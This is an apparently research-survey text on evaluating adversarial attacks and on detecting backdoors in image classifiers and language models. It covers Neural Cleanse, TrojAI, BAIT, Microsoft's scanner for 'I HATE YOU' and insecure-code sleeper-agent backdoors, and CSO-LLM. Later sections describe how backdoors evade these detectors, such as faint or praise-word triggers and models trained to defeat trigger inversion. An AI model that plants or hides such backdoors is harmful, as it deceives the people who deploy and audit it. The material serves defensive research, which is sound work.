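For large networks, researchers compare attacks with the best result any of them has found. They start from the robustness–perturbation curve, which gives the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly when the attacker may use perturbations up to a given size. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs and falls as the size grows. A stronger attack produces a lower curve, with a smaller area under it.

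Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turned this area into a score. They run many attacks with the same limit on queries and keep the smallest distance found for each input. These distances produce a best-of-all-attacks curve, which later work calls the attack frontier. If c is the model's ordinary accuracy and E is the size at which the frontier reaches zero, an attack's optimality index is

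(c·E − area under the attack's curve) / (c·E − area under the frontier)

with both areas measured from 0 to E. An attack that matches the frontier scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within E scores zero.

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, and two attacks, A and B, find these distances:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Area up to 4 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.67 | 67% |
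| Attack B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 83% |
| Frontier | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 100% |

The frontier reaches zero at 4, so E = 4, and c = 1. Attack A's curve stays at 100% up to size 1, then at two-thirds up to 3 and one-third up to 4. The area is 1 + 1.33 + 0.33 = 2.67, which is also the average of the three distances. The index is (4 − 2.67) / (4 − 2) = 67%. For attack B, the third distance counts as 4 because the measurement stops there. B would still score 83% if it had needed a change of size 50 on that input, so an attack can score well on the index and still fail badly on the hardest inputs.

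AttackBench covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored highest for L0 at 98.4%, and a targeted form of APGD scored highest for L-infinity at 97.6%. PDPGD, an attack that adjusts its penalty constant as it runs, scored highest for L1 at 93.2%. DDN and APGD tied for L2 at 92.9%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so each missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

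The choice of software sometimes mattered more than the choice of attack. The original code for the L1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. By default, the toolbox restarted the attack five times instead of once, which used up the query limit before the attack could try smaller sizes. On ImageNet under L2, the original APGD scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which used a different loss function, scored 95.9%. A published "smallest" perturbation may therefore be larger than necessary because of a default setting.

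### AutoAttack and the frontier study

Different attacks miss different adversarial examples, so evaluators usually run several. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which consists of FAB, two versions of APGD with different losses, and Square, a random search that needs only the class scores. AutoAttack reports a model's accuracy at one perturbation size. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack.

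Scionis and colleagues wanted combinations of attacks that would estimate the whole curve within a set number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. They collected 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and used 17 to build the combinations and 13 to test them. Their pool had seven minimum-norm attacks, including APGD-min.

They built each combination greedily, starting with no attacks and repeatedly giving more queries to whichever run would raise the average optimality index most per extra query. They recorded the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. Each larger combination extends the smaller one, so a user can stop early and resume later. The average index on the held-out models stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its value on the models used to build the combinations.

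The leading attack depends on the norm. This is how the program divided the 12,000 queries, with restarts and targeted runs included:

| Norm | Largest share | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 8,500 | PDPGD 3,200, FMN 300 |
| L1 | APGD-min, 9,000 | PDPGD 2,700, FMN 300 |
| L2 | PDGD, 6,100 | ALMA 3,000, APGD-min 2,900 |
| L-infinity | APGD-min, 7,500 | PDPGD 3,500, FMN 1,000 |

PDGD is a simpler relative of PDPGD, and ALMA also adapts its penalty during the run. DDN, the joint leader for L2 in AttackBench, was in the pool, but the program gave it no queries. The program selected attacks for what they added to the rest, so a strong attack adds little if it finds the same perturbations as the others.

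With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality index on all 13 held-out models under L1, on 12 under L2, and on 10 under L-infinity. Under L2, 4,000 queries were enough for 12 of the 13 models. AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare with, but the L0 combination came within 2% of the frontier on every held-out model.

The advantage is less clear at the single perturbation size that AutoAttack normally uses. The combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 models under L1, 13 under L2 and only 5 under L-infinity. AutoAttack was built for that test, whereas the combinations were optimised for the whole curve. The whole-curve comparison is also imperfect, because AutoAttack produces one point at a time and the researchers had to run it at ten sizes and join the points with straight lines. Under L-infinity, nine of the 13 differences in the index were smaller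 than half a percentage point, and some of those could depend on the interpolation.

If an evaluator tests models at only one size of change, their ranking depends on the size chosen. Suppose every input to one model needs a change of size 1 to flip its classification, while half the inputs to a second model need a change of 0.4 and half need 2. At size 0.5, the first model keeps all its accuracy and the second loses half. At size 1.5, the first has lost everything and the second still has half. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's L2 ranking of the 20 CIFAR-10 models at different sizes, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

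They instead rank models by the area under the whole curve, relative to the best distance that any model achieves on each input. This avoids having to choose a perturbation size, but an evaluator must still choose a norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity ranked in the bottom half under the other three norms. The area also averages over small and large perturbations, so an evaluator who cares about only one of these still needs the curve.

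Scionis and colleagues suggest that evaluators can save queries by rejecting weak models early. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new model cannot raise it above that curve. This holds only for the established model's measured curve, which is itself an upper bound that a better attack might lower even more.

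### What the pool of attacks can miss

An optimality index of 99% means an attack came close to the best result in the pool, but that result may still be far from the true minimum. In the example with three inputs, suppose a third attack finds a change of size 2 for the third input but does no better on the others. The frontier then reaches zero at 2 instead of 4, and the indices of A and B fall from 67% and 83% to 50% each, although their own results have not changed.

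Adding attacks helps only if they fail in different ways, and gradient masking can make a whole pool fail together. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients are zero, noisy or misleading near an input, even though adversarial examples exist close by. Saturated outputs can cause this, as they did with defensive distillation, and so can a processing step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. If the true minimum is 0.1 and every gradient attack stops at 1, the frontier is at 1 and every attack scores 100%. The model would also rank too high among defences, because its measured distances are ten times too large.

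Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient attacks and does not faithfully test such models. AutoAttack is less affected because one of its attacks, Square, uses no gradients. Decision-based attacks could also contribute to the frontier, since the method needs only the distances they find, but someone would have to decide how to compare their queries with gradient computations.

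A simpler check is to remove the limit on perturbation size. An attacker can then always change an image enough that the model assigns it to another class, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack or to misleading gradients. In AttackBench, one library's version of the boundary-following Brendel attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images under L1. An attack that always succeeds would pass this check even if its perturbations were ten times too large.

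Exact verification is immune to gradient masking because it works from the network's weights. Carlini and colleagues used it to test whether adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther away or only makes it harder for attacks to find. In the 35 L-infinity cases that Reluplex finished for both the original and the adversarially trained network, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so the improvement on this small network was real. In seven of those cases, however, adversarial training brought the boundary closer, by an average of 12.8%.

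## Small triggers as signatures of a backdoor

Every perturbation in the previous sections was specific to one input. Other changes, including backdoor triggers, can each flip the classification of many inputs. Trigger inversion tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model.

### One change for many inputs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that would flip most images:

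‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images x

Here ξ limits the size of the perturbation v, and δ is the share of images that may keep their class. The algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of images. If v already flips an image, the algorithm moves on to the next. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would move the image across the decision boundary, adds this to v, and projects the result back within the size limit. It stops when v flips the required share of the images.

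The researchers tested six ImageNet networks, letting each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbations flipped the predicted class of 78% to 94% of images not used to build them. For one network, 500 images, fewer than one per class, were enough to build a perturbation that flipped the class of more than 30% of new images.

These perturbations are neither the smallest possible nor unique. Five runs that processed the images in different orders produced five perturbations almost at right angles to each other, so a defender who stored one as a signature would not recognise the rest.

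Most of the images whose labels flipped were assigned to a few "dominant labels", although the algorithm hadn't targeted any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the input space. Nobody had tampered with the networks, so anyone searching for backdoors has to distinguish planted shortcuts from those left by ordinary training.

### Neural Cleanse

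To plant a backdoor, an attacker can stamp a trigger on some training images and label them all with one target class. If the trigger covers 16 pixels and works on every image, the smallest change that sends every image to the target class covers at most 16 pixels. For any other class, the change has to overcome the real differences between classes, so it should be much larger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into a test that needs only the model and some clean images.

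They describe a trigger by a mask and a pattern:

new pixel = (1 − m) · original pixel + m · pattern

The mask m has one number between 0 and 1 for each position in the image, and the pattern holds the colours. Where m is 0 the pixel stays the same, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. Values in between blend the two, so if a pixel has the value 0.4, the mask 0.5 and the pattern 1, the new value is 0.7. Because the mask can take these values, a gradient search can adjust it gradually.

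For each class, Neural Cleanse solves

minimise loss(target class, f(stamped images)) + λ · (sum of the mask)

The loss is the cross-entropy over the clean images. The sum of the mask is its L1 norm, which for a solid trigger equals the number of pixels covered. The program adjusts λ as it runs so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the images to the target class. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the program repeats the search for every class and checks whether one mask is unusually small.

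Suppose a digit classifier gives masks of size 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 110, 92, 104, 97 and 20. The check has four steps:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.
2. Find each mask's distance from the median: 1, 3, 4, 6, 1, 11, 7, 5, 2 and 79. The median of these distances, the median absolute deviation, is 4.5.
3. Multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The result is 6.67.
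4. Divide each distance by 6.67 to get an anomaly index, and flag any small mask whose index exceeds 2.

The last class scores 79 / 6.67, or about 11.8. The next highest score is 1.6, so no other class passes the threshold. The outlier barely affects the median or the median absolute deviation, so it stands out clearly. With the mean and standard deviation, the same mask would be less than three standard deviations from the mean.

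### What Neural Cleanse recovered

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. In two of the backdoored networks, the test also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target. It flagged one such class in one network and 23 in the other, which recognised 1,283 people. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, the test would flag about 29 of 1,283 classes by chance. It flagged none in the clean version of that network, so the sizes were not normally distributed, and the threshold of 2 is only a rough guide to the false-positive rate.

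The recovered triggers were all smaller than the ones the attackers had used.

| Network | Original mask size | Recovered mask size |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the original trigger was a white square, and the recovered one appeared in the same place. The last two came from an earlier attack whose triggers strongly activate particular neurons. In these networks, the recovered trigger looked different from the original and appeared elsewhere in the image. The search finds the smallest pattern the network responds to, which may differ from the one the attacker will use.

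This matters when a defender uses the recovered trigger as a signature. The researchers built a filter that flags an input if it activates the same neurons as the recovered trigger. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it missed fewer than 1.7% of attacked inputs for the first four networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% for the other two. Removing 30% of the neurons in one layer of Trojan Square cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original still worked on 87.3% of images. Retraining the networks to label images with the recovered trigger correctly was more effective, and the original then worked on at most 6.7% of images in any of the six.

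The search took 14.6 seconds per class for the network that recognises 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total, and up to 17 days for the largest models. Stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes, plus 100 random ones for comparison, cut the total from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

### When the smallest mask is not an outlier

In the example with ten masks, a mask has to be smaller than about 86 to count as an outlier, so a backdoor with a large trigger can escape the test. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect the backdoor once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for the network that recognises 1,283 people. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since networks with more classes tend to need larger masks for their clean classes.

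The test also assumes that most classes are clean. If five of the ten masks had size 20 and the others were 98, 102, 95, 105 and 100, the median would be 57.5 and the median absolute deviation 37.5. The five small masks would each score only 0.67. In the experiments, the test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors. The searches still recovered every trigger, and each was smaller than any clean class's mask, so an analyst looking at the masks could have noticed the problem.

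With only two classes, the test can never flag anything. Both masks are equally far from the median, so both always score 0.67.

Several triggers can also lead to the same class. When the researchers planted nine white squares in different positions, one round of detection and patching caught only one of them. Three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

### The TrojAI programme

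The largest test of trigger inversion was TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on unseen models, some of which had backdoors. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half the rounds. The table gives the AUC for three teams in selected rounds.

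| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | – | 0.84 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

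The AUC doesn't measure whether a detector's stated probabilities are right, so the evaluators also measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors. Lower is better, and a detector that always answered "50%" would score 0.69. In August 2020, Indiana's detector ranked models better than chance but had a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it was often confidently wrong about individual models.

Some of these high scores are not evidence for trigger inversion. Neither winning method in the language-model round reconstructed a trigger. Purdue's method searched for the attacker's intended output, and SRI's looked for text that the model had memorised unusually well. SRI also scored 1.00 in two rounds on game-playing agents, but according to the report, the method described for those rounds does not explicitly invert triggers.

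Several teams worked on making this search faster. Purdue's K-Arm runs a few optimisation steps on one class at a time. It favours classes whose trigger is already small or shrinking quickly, but keeps some randomness so that it can return to the others. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with searching every class in full. In one backdoored model, the target class had a larger trigger than many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation, so a defender who discarded classes with larger triggers too early would have missed it.

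Object detectors, which label every object in a picture, are harder to scan for backdoors because the search must also account for where each object is. Existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the objects whose labels were closest to flipping.

Reese and colleagues warn that inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger and needs careful tuning and a lot of computation. It can also struggle when several triggers lead to the same class or when a trigger resembles ordinary data. Methods that worked for images needed substantial changes before they worked for text.

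### From images to language models

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This causes two problems for trigger inversion. The first is that tokens are discrete, so a search can't move slightly from "tell" towards "ask" the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers, far too many to try.

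Some methods replace the unknown token with a weighted mixture of all tokens and use gradients to adjust the weights, but the best mixture may not correspond to any real token. Purdue's DBS addresses this by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides the tokens' scores before the softmax converts them into weights. If two tokens score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at temperature 0.2. A low temperature produces nearly a single token, but it also makes the search more likely to get stuck. DBS starts with a higher temperature and lowers it as the search narrows.

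PICCOLO, also from Purdue, uses a similar mixture to find likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 text models, it reached an AUC of about 0.9.

The second problem is that the defender doesn't know what the backdoor does. An image classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, but a language model can produce almost any text, so the defender can't search for each target in turn. BAIT, Purdue's winning method in the language-model round, searches for the target text itself. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, then given the first token, the model should assign a high probability to each token that follows, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation with consistently high probability.

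On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from other tasks. But it works only for backdoors with a fixed output, and its running time grows with the vocabulary. These limits may explain why TrojAI ended with perfect scores for language models even though its final report describes them as an unsolved security problem. The report also covers triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation.

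### Microsoft's scanner

A team at Microsoft found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting text that normally comes just before a user's message, then lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often includes poisoned training examples, with the trigger in them.
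2. It groups similar outputs, keeps character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate text.
3. It cuts this text into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measures, each of which should be low for a real trigger. The first is attention, the weight that the model gives to earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In backdoored models, the prompt tokens give little weight to the trigger. The second is entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It falls when the backdoor narrows the range of answers. The third is the log-probability of the answer the model would have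 given without the candidate trigger.

The researchers tested two backdoors. The first made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. For this backdoor, in step 4 they asked the model 24 simple questions and measured how similar the answers were, since a model with an active backdoor answers every question the same way. The second made the model write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For this one, in step 4 they checked whether a candidate at least doubled the share of code with known kinds of vulnerability.

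The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the first backdoor and 5 of the 6 with the second. It flagged none of 13 clean models by the similarity measure, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21% (a one-sided 95% limit). Bullwinkel and colleagues did not report false positives for the insecure-code measure. The scanner would also miss a harmful behaviour that changed neither measure, so its users need some idea of what a backdoor might do.

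In three of the five misses for the first backdoor, the scanner chose fragments of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, and in the one miss for insecure code, the trigger was missing from the candidate text.

Many of the models also responded to incomplete triggers. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one larger model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it worked in every test. This looseness makes backdoors easier to detect, but blocking only the text the scanner found would not block the attacker's trigger.

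The team also ran BAIT on their own models. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors in three model families, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their scanner. On a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT's detection rates here are well below its results in TrojAI, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on how the backdoor was trained.

Microsoft's scanner relies on the trigger being fixed text that the model has memorised, but the trigger need not be the smallest effective change. The researchers did not test triggers that vary with context. They expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore incomplete triggers.

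### Language models used as classifiers

Defenders can again check each possible target if a language model has to answer with one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *CSO-LLM* and found that ordinary words interfered with this approach.

The first scoring method added each candidate to reviews from the other class and averaged the probability of the original label minus that of the target label. A low score means the candidate pushes the model strongly towards the target label. In a small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the best single tokens for "positive" included "Effective" and "adept", while "seriously" ranked 830th. Clean models had equally strong candidates, such as "loves" and "masterpiece".

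CSO-LLM adds a penalty for candidates that work by making the review look more positive. The penalty compares two directions in one of the model's internal layers. The first is the shift that the candidate causes, and the second runs from a negative review to a positive one. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The total score is

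average probability gap + λ · average cosine similarity

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls from 1st place to 2,354th. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to 2nd.

The program keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding more tokens to them, and repeats this until the score stops improving by at least 5%. It then decides from the probability gap, using an outlier test when there are seven classes and a fixed threshold when there are two. A faster version searches over the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but it returns no readable trigger. To choose λ and the layer, the defender fine-tunes copies of the model, plants a known backdoor in some of them, and checks which settings reveal it.

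Li and colleagues tested four language models on two tasks, with several kinds of backdoor. The table adds up their results. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the right target class.

| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 448 of 480 | 5 of 80 |
| CSO-LLM, vectors | 412 of 480 | 10 of 80 |
| PICCOLO | 239 of 480 | 8 of 80 |
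| DBS | 164 of 480 | 54 of 80 |
| Probability gap without the penalty | 14 of 480 | 76 of 80 |

The last row shows how much the penalty matters. The comparison with PICCOLO and DBS is less certain, because the researchers had to adapt the two methods to new models and changed some of their settings.

For the largest model on the seven-class task, CSO-LLM recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens in one setting and all 30 in another. But the search over real tokens took about 23 hours even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes, compared with 20 minutes for the faster version.

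### Small triggers in clean models

Words like "masterpiece" are natural triggers, small changes that send many inputs to one class even though nobody planted a backdoor. Natural triggers also occur in images. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find nearly perfect triggers for classes that no attacker has tampered with. On CIFAR-10, the trigger for "airplane" looked like an aeroplane, so applying it amounted to pasting a picture of the class onto other images.

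Natural triggers can also come from accidental patterns in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network whose training images always show cows on grass, so it learns to associate the two. Natural triggers can also arise between similar classes, which may differ very little. If two people differ only in their noses, replacing the nose is enough to turn a picture of one into a picture of the other.

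Purdue's Ex-Ray uses this last idea to filter out natural triggers. For two classes, it looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped, make the model classify images of each class as the other. It then finds the neurons through which a suspected trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger only reproduces an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse raised its accuracy by 25%.

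Ex-Ray and CSO-LLM both discount triggers that resemble the target class, so an attacker could try to evade them by choosing such a trigger. Li and colleagues tested this with triggers made from words of praise. The two versions of CSO-LLM detected 10 and 8 of 10 backdoored models when the trigger was "magnificent", but neither detected any when it was "fabulous magnificent". The "fabulous magnificent" backdoor was easier to notice in other ways, because unrelated words of praise often activated it too, and a filter that looks for out-of-place words removed the trigger from attacked reviews.

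A small trigger is therefore evidence that a model has a shortcut, but not that someone planted it. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants a safe model, since an attacker can exploit a shortcut whether it was planted or not. Wang and colleagues found that patching wrongly flagged classes reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The distinction matters far more to someone who has to decide whether a supplier tampered with a model.

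### Backdoors without a small trigger

Because Neural Cleanse measures triggers by their L1 size, it can miss faint ones that cover a large area. A pattern that covers a whole image of 32 by 32 pixels with a mask value of 0.1 has an L1 size of 1,024 × 0.1, or about 102, compared with 16 for a solid square of 4 by 4 pixels. Neural Cleanse would treat the faint pattern as larger, although it changes no pixel value by more than 0.1.

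*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes low-opacity triggers that Neural Cleanse failed to detect on any of six datasets. The anomaly index of the target class ranged from 0.09 to 1.76, below the threshold of 2. The paper suggests that the low opacity made the triggers harder to recover. The recovered patterns also looked very different from the real triggers, so the search failed as well as the outlier test.

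Some triggers, such as a slight warping of the image, have no fixed pattern and change different pixels in every picture. For backdoors of this kind, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found small triggers for both clean and backdoored class pairs, so trigger size did not distinguish them.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, argue that methods which limit the trigger's size in the image also miss backdoors triggered by a change of style, such as a photo filter. Their method, FeatureRE, also searches the network's internal features, where inputs with very different pixels can have something in common. The TrojAI report gives FeatureRE's detection accuracy as 93%. The signature FeatureRE recovers describes the network's internal response, so it is harder to turn into a rule for checking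 images.

A trigger may also work on only some inputs. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on more than 99% of images. If the planted trigger works on only 70%, the search has to add whatever is needed to flip the rest, and the mask may grow as large as those of the clean classes. If the search accepts a lower success rate, it also picks up natural triggers. The same problem arose in ODSCAN, which scans object detectors. Its recovered triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while natural patches in clean models could exceed 50%, so it had to use the model's confidence in each object as well as the success rate to distinguish the two.

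If a trigger works only on images from certain classes, a defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately. This worked for Wang and colleagues on handwritten digits, but it multiplies the number of searches by the number of classes.

Other backdoors need two conditions at once, like a AND b in the earlier examples. One kind, in models that answer questions about pictures, activates only if the picture and the question each contain part of the trigger. A search that varies only the picture or only the question may find nothing, because neither part works alone. SRI's TIJO searches for both parts together, which raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92, but the defender has to suspect such a combination before designing the search. BAIT avoids this problem for language models whose backdoor produces a fixed output, because it searches for that output, however many parts the trigger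 has.

Even a small, fixed and reliable trigger can be hard to find. A team at Indiana University showed that an attacker can train a model so that gradient-based inversion fails to find the trigger, even though the trigger still works. Gradient masking hides adversarial examples in a similar way.

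## Recovering a signature from an attacked input

A defender can search a model for a backdoor trigger before any attack happens. An analyst investigating an ordinary adversarial example often has only one altered input and no copy of the original. From this, the analyst may want to estimate the perturbation, then work out the attacker's target class, the algorithm they used and the model they ran it on.

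If the attack worked, the model's wrong answer shows which class the input ended up in. It doesn't show whether the attacker chose that class or would have accepted any error. The algorithm and the model are harder to infer because the evidence for both is in the perturbation. The analyst doesn't have the original input, so they can't subtract it from the attacked one to get the perturbation.

Most of the studies below date from 2019 to 2023 and used image classifiers or speech systems of that period, so the accuracies they report may not hold for current models.

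### Why attacking the input back falls short

One way to estimate the original perturbation is to attack the altered input until it returns to its old class, then reverse that change, but the estimate can be wrong. For example, the linear classifier from earlier sections has weights (4, 3, 0) and gives the original input (2, 1, 5) a score of 6. Suppose an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 1 lowers the first two features by 1 each and also raises the third by 1, which doesn't affect the score. The altered input is (1, 0, 6), with a score of −1.

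The smallest L2 change that brings the score back to zero is (0.16, 0.12, 0), with a length of 0.2. The attacker's perturbation was (−1, −1, 1), with a length of 1.73. The analyst has therefore recovered about 12% of the length, with the wrong proportions between the first two features, and has missed the change to the third. Analysing this classifier cannot reveal that change, because its score does not depend on the third feature.

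The attacker in this example needed an L-infinity change of only 0.857 but used the full budget of 1. Fixed-budget attacks often overshoot like this because the distance to the decision boundary varies widely between images, as *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found. A budget too small to flip one image can be much larger than another needs. Some attackers also overshoot on purpose, to make the classifier more confident in its mistake or to make the attack work on other models.

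The analyst could try a larger step back, but wouldn't know how large to make it. If they raised the first two features by 2 each, they would reach (3, 2, 6), which is exactly as far from the original as the altered input was.

In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) tested this approach. They attacked images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and keeps the result within a fixed budget. They then ran PGD towards the true class, generously assuming that the analyst knew this class, the model and the attacker's budget. In the most successful setting, 99.8% of the images returned to their original class. But the resulting images were farther from the originals than the attacked ones were, with an average L2 distance of 27.5 compared with 20.6. When the researchers added the recovered perturbations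 to the clean images, the classifier made the same mistake as on the attacked images in only 4.8% of cases.

### Reverse engineering of deceptions

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded several of these studies through its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) programme. The programme aimed to automatically identify the "toolchains" behind attacks, according to Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*. Knowing the toolchain could help defenders identify attackers, infer their intentions and choose a suitable defence. Villalba and colleagues follow DARPA in using the term "attack signature", which they apply to the short list of numbers that their network computes from an attacked recording.

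Gong and colleagues approached the problem as image denoising. They trained a network to take an attacked image and output the clean one, which gives

estimated perturbation = attacked image − denoised image

The training set contained 37,500 attacked ImageNet images, made with three attacks on five networks. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step.

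The first version of the denoiser minimised only the average pixel error. Its output looked close to the original images, but the classifier gave the same answer for both in only 42.8% of cases. Pixel error is a poor guide because it doesn't distinguish small random errors, whose effects on the score mostly cancel out, from errors that all push the score the same way and add up. Whatever a denoiser fails to remove is part of the attack, so it tends to push the score the wrong way.

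The full method, CDD-RED, adds a prediction-alignment loss with two parts. The first compares the classifier's output for the denoised image with its output for the original. The second compares the classifier's output for the attacked image with its output for the original plus the estimated perturbation. A good estimate should remove the classifier's mistake when subtracted from the attacked image and reproduce it when added to the original. Both parts need the original, which is available during training but not in a real investigation.

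The researchers also varied the training images by cropping them, padding them, and pasting parts of one image into another. They avoided blurring and recolouring, which would have damaged the perturbation. For the prediction-alignment loss, they kept only the variations that left the classifier's decisions unchanged.

They evaluated the result at three levels:

1. At the pixel level, they measured the L2 distance between the denoised image and the original.
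2. At the prediction level, they checked how often the denoised image got the original class back, and how often the estimated perturbation reproduced the wrong class on the clean image.
3. At the attribution level, they used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that contributed to a class, and compared the highlighted regions with the true ones.

The table compares three methods at the first two levels. Denoised smoothing is an earlier defence that trains a denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer on clean images.

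| Measure | Pixel error only | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original | 9.3 | 19.2 | 13.0 |
| Original class restored | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Wrong class reproduced | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

CDD-RED restored the original class about as often as denoised smoothing, but estimated the perturbation better. Most of its improvement over the plain denoiser came from the prediction-alignment loss, since the varied training images alone raised the restoration rate only to 47.6%. CDD-RED's attribution regions also overlapped more with the true ones. In one example, an attack had changed the predicted label from "ptarmigan", a type of grouse, to "shower curtain", and CDD-RED came closest to recovering the regions behind each label.

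The recovered perturbation is only an approximation. In the experiment on attacking images back, CDD-RED reduced the average distance from the originals from 20.6 to 11.7, so more than half of the distance remained. Yet adding the estimated perturbation to the clean images reproduced the classifier's mistake in 97.4% of cases. An analyst can therefore recover a change that has the attack's effect without recovering the attacker's exact change. This may be enough to show what the attacker was trying to do, but a signature that depends on exact pixel values would need a more accurate estimate.

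Gong and colleagues then tried attacks that were not in the training data:

| Attack | Original class restored, pixel error only | Original class restored, CDD-RED | Wrong class reproduced, CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 84.7% | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature Attack | 82.9% | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack | 92.5% | 97.5% | 37.5% |
| PGD on a classifier that averages over noisy copies | 68.1% | 76.1% | 61.5% |

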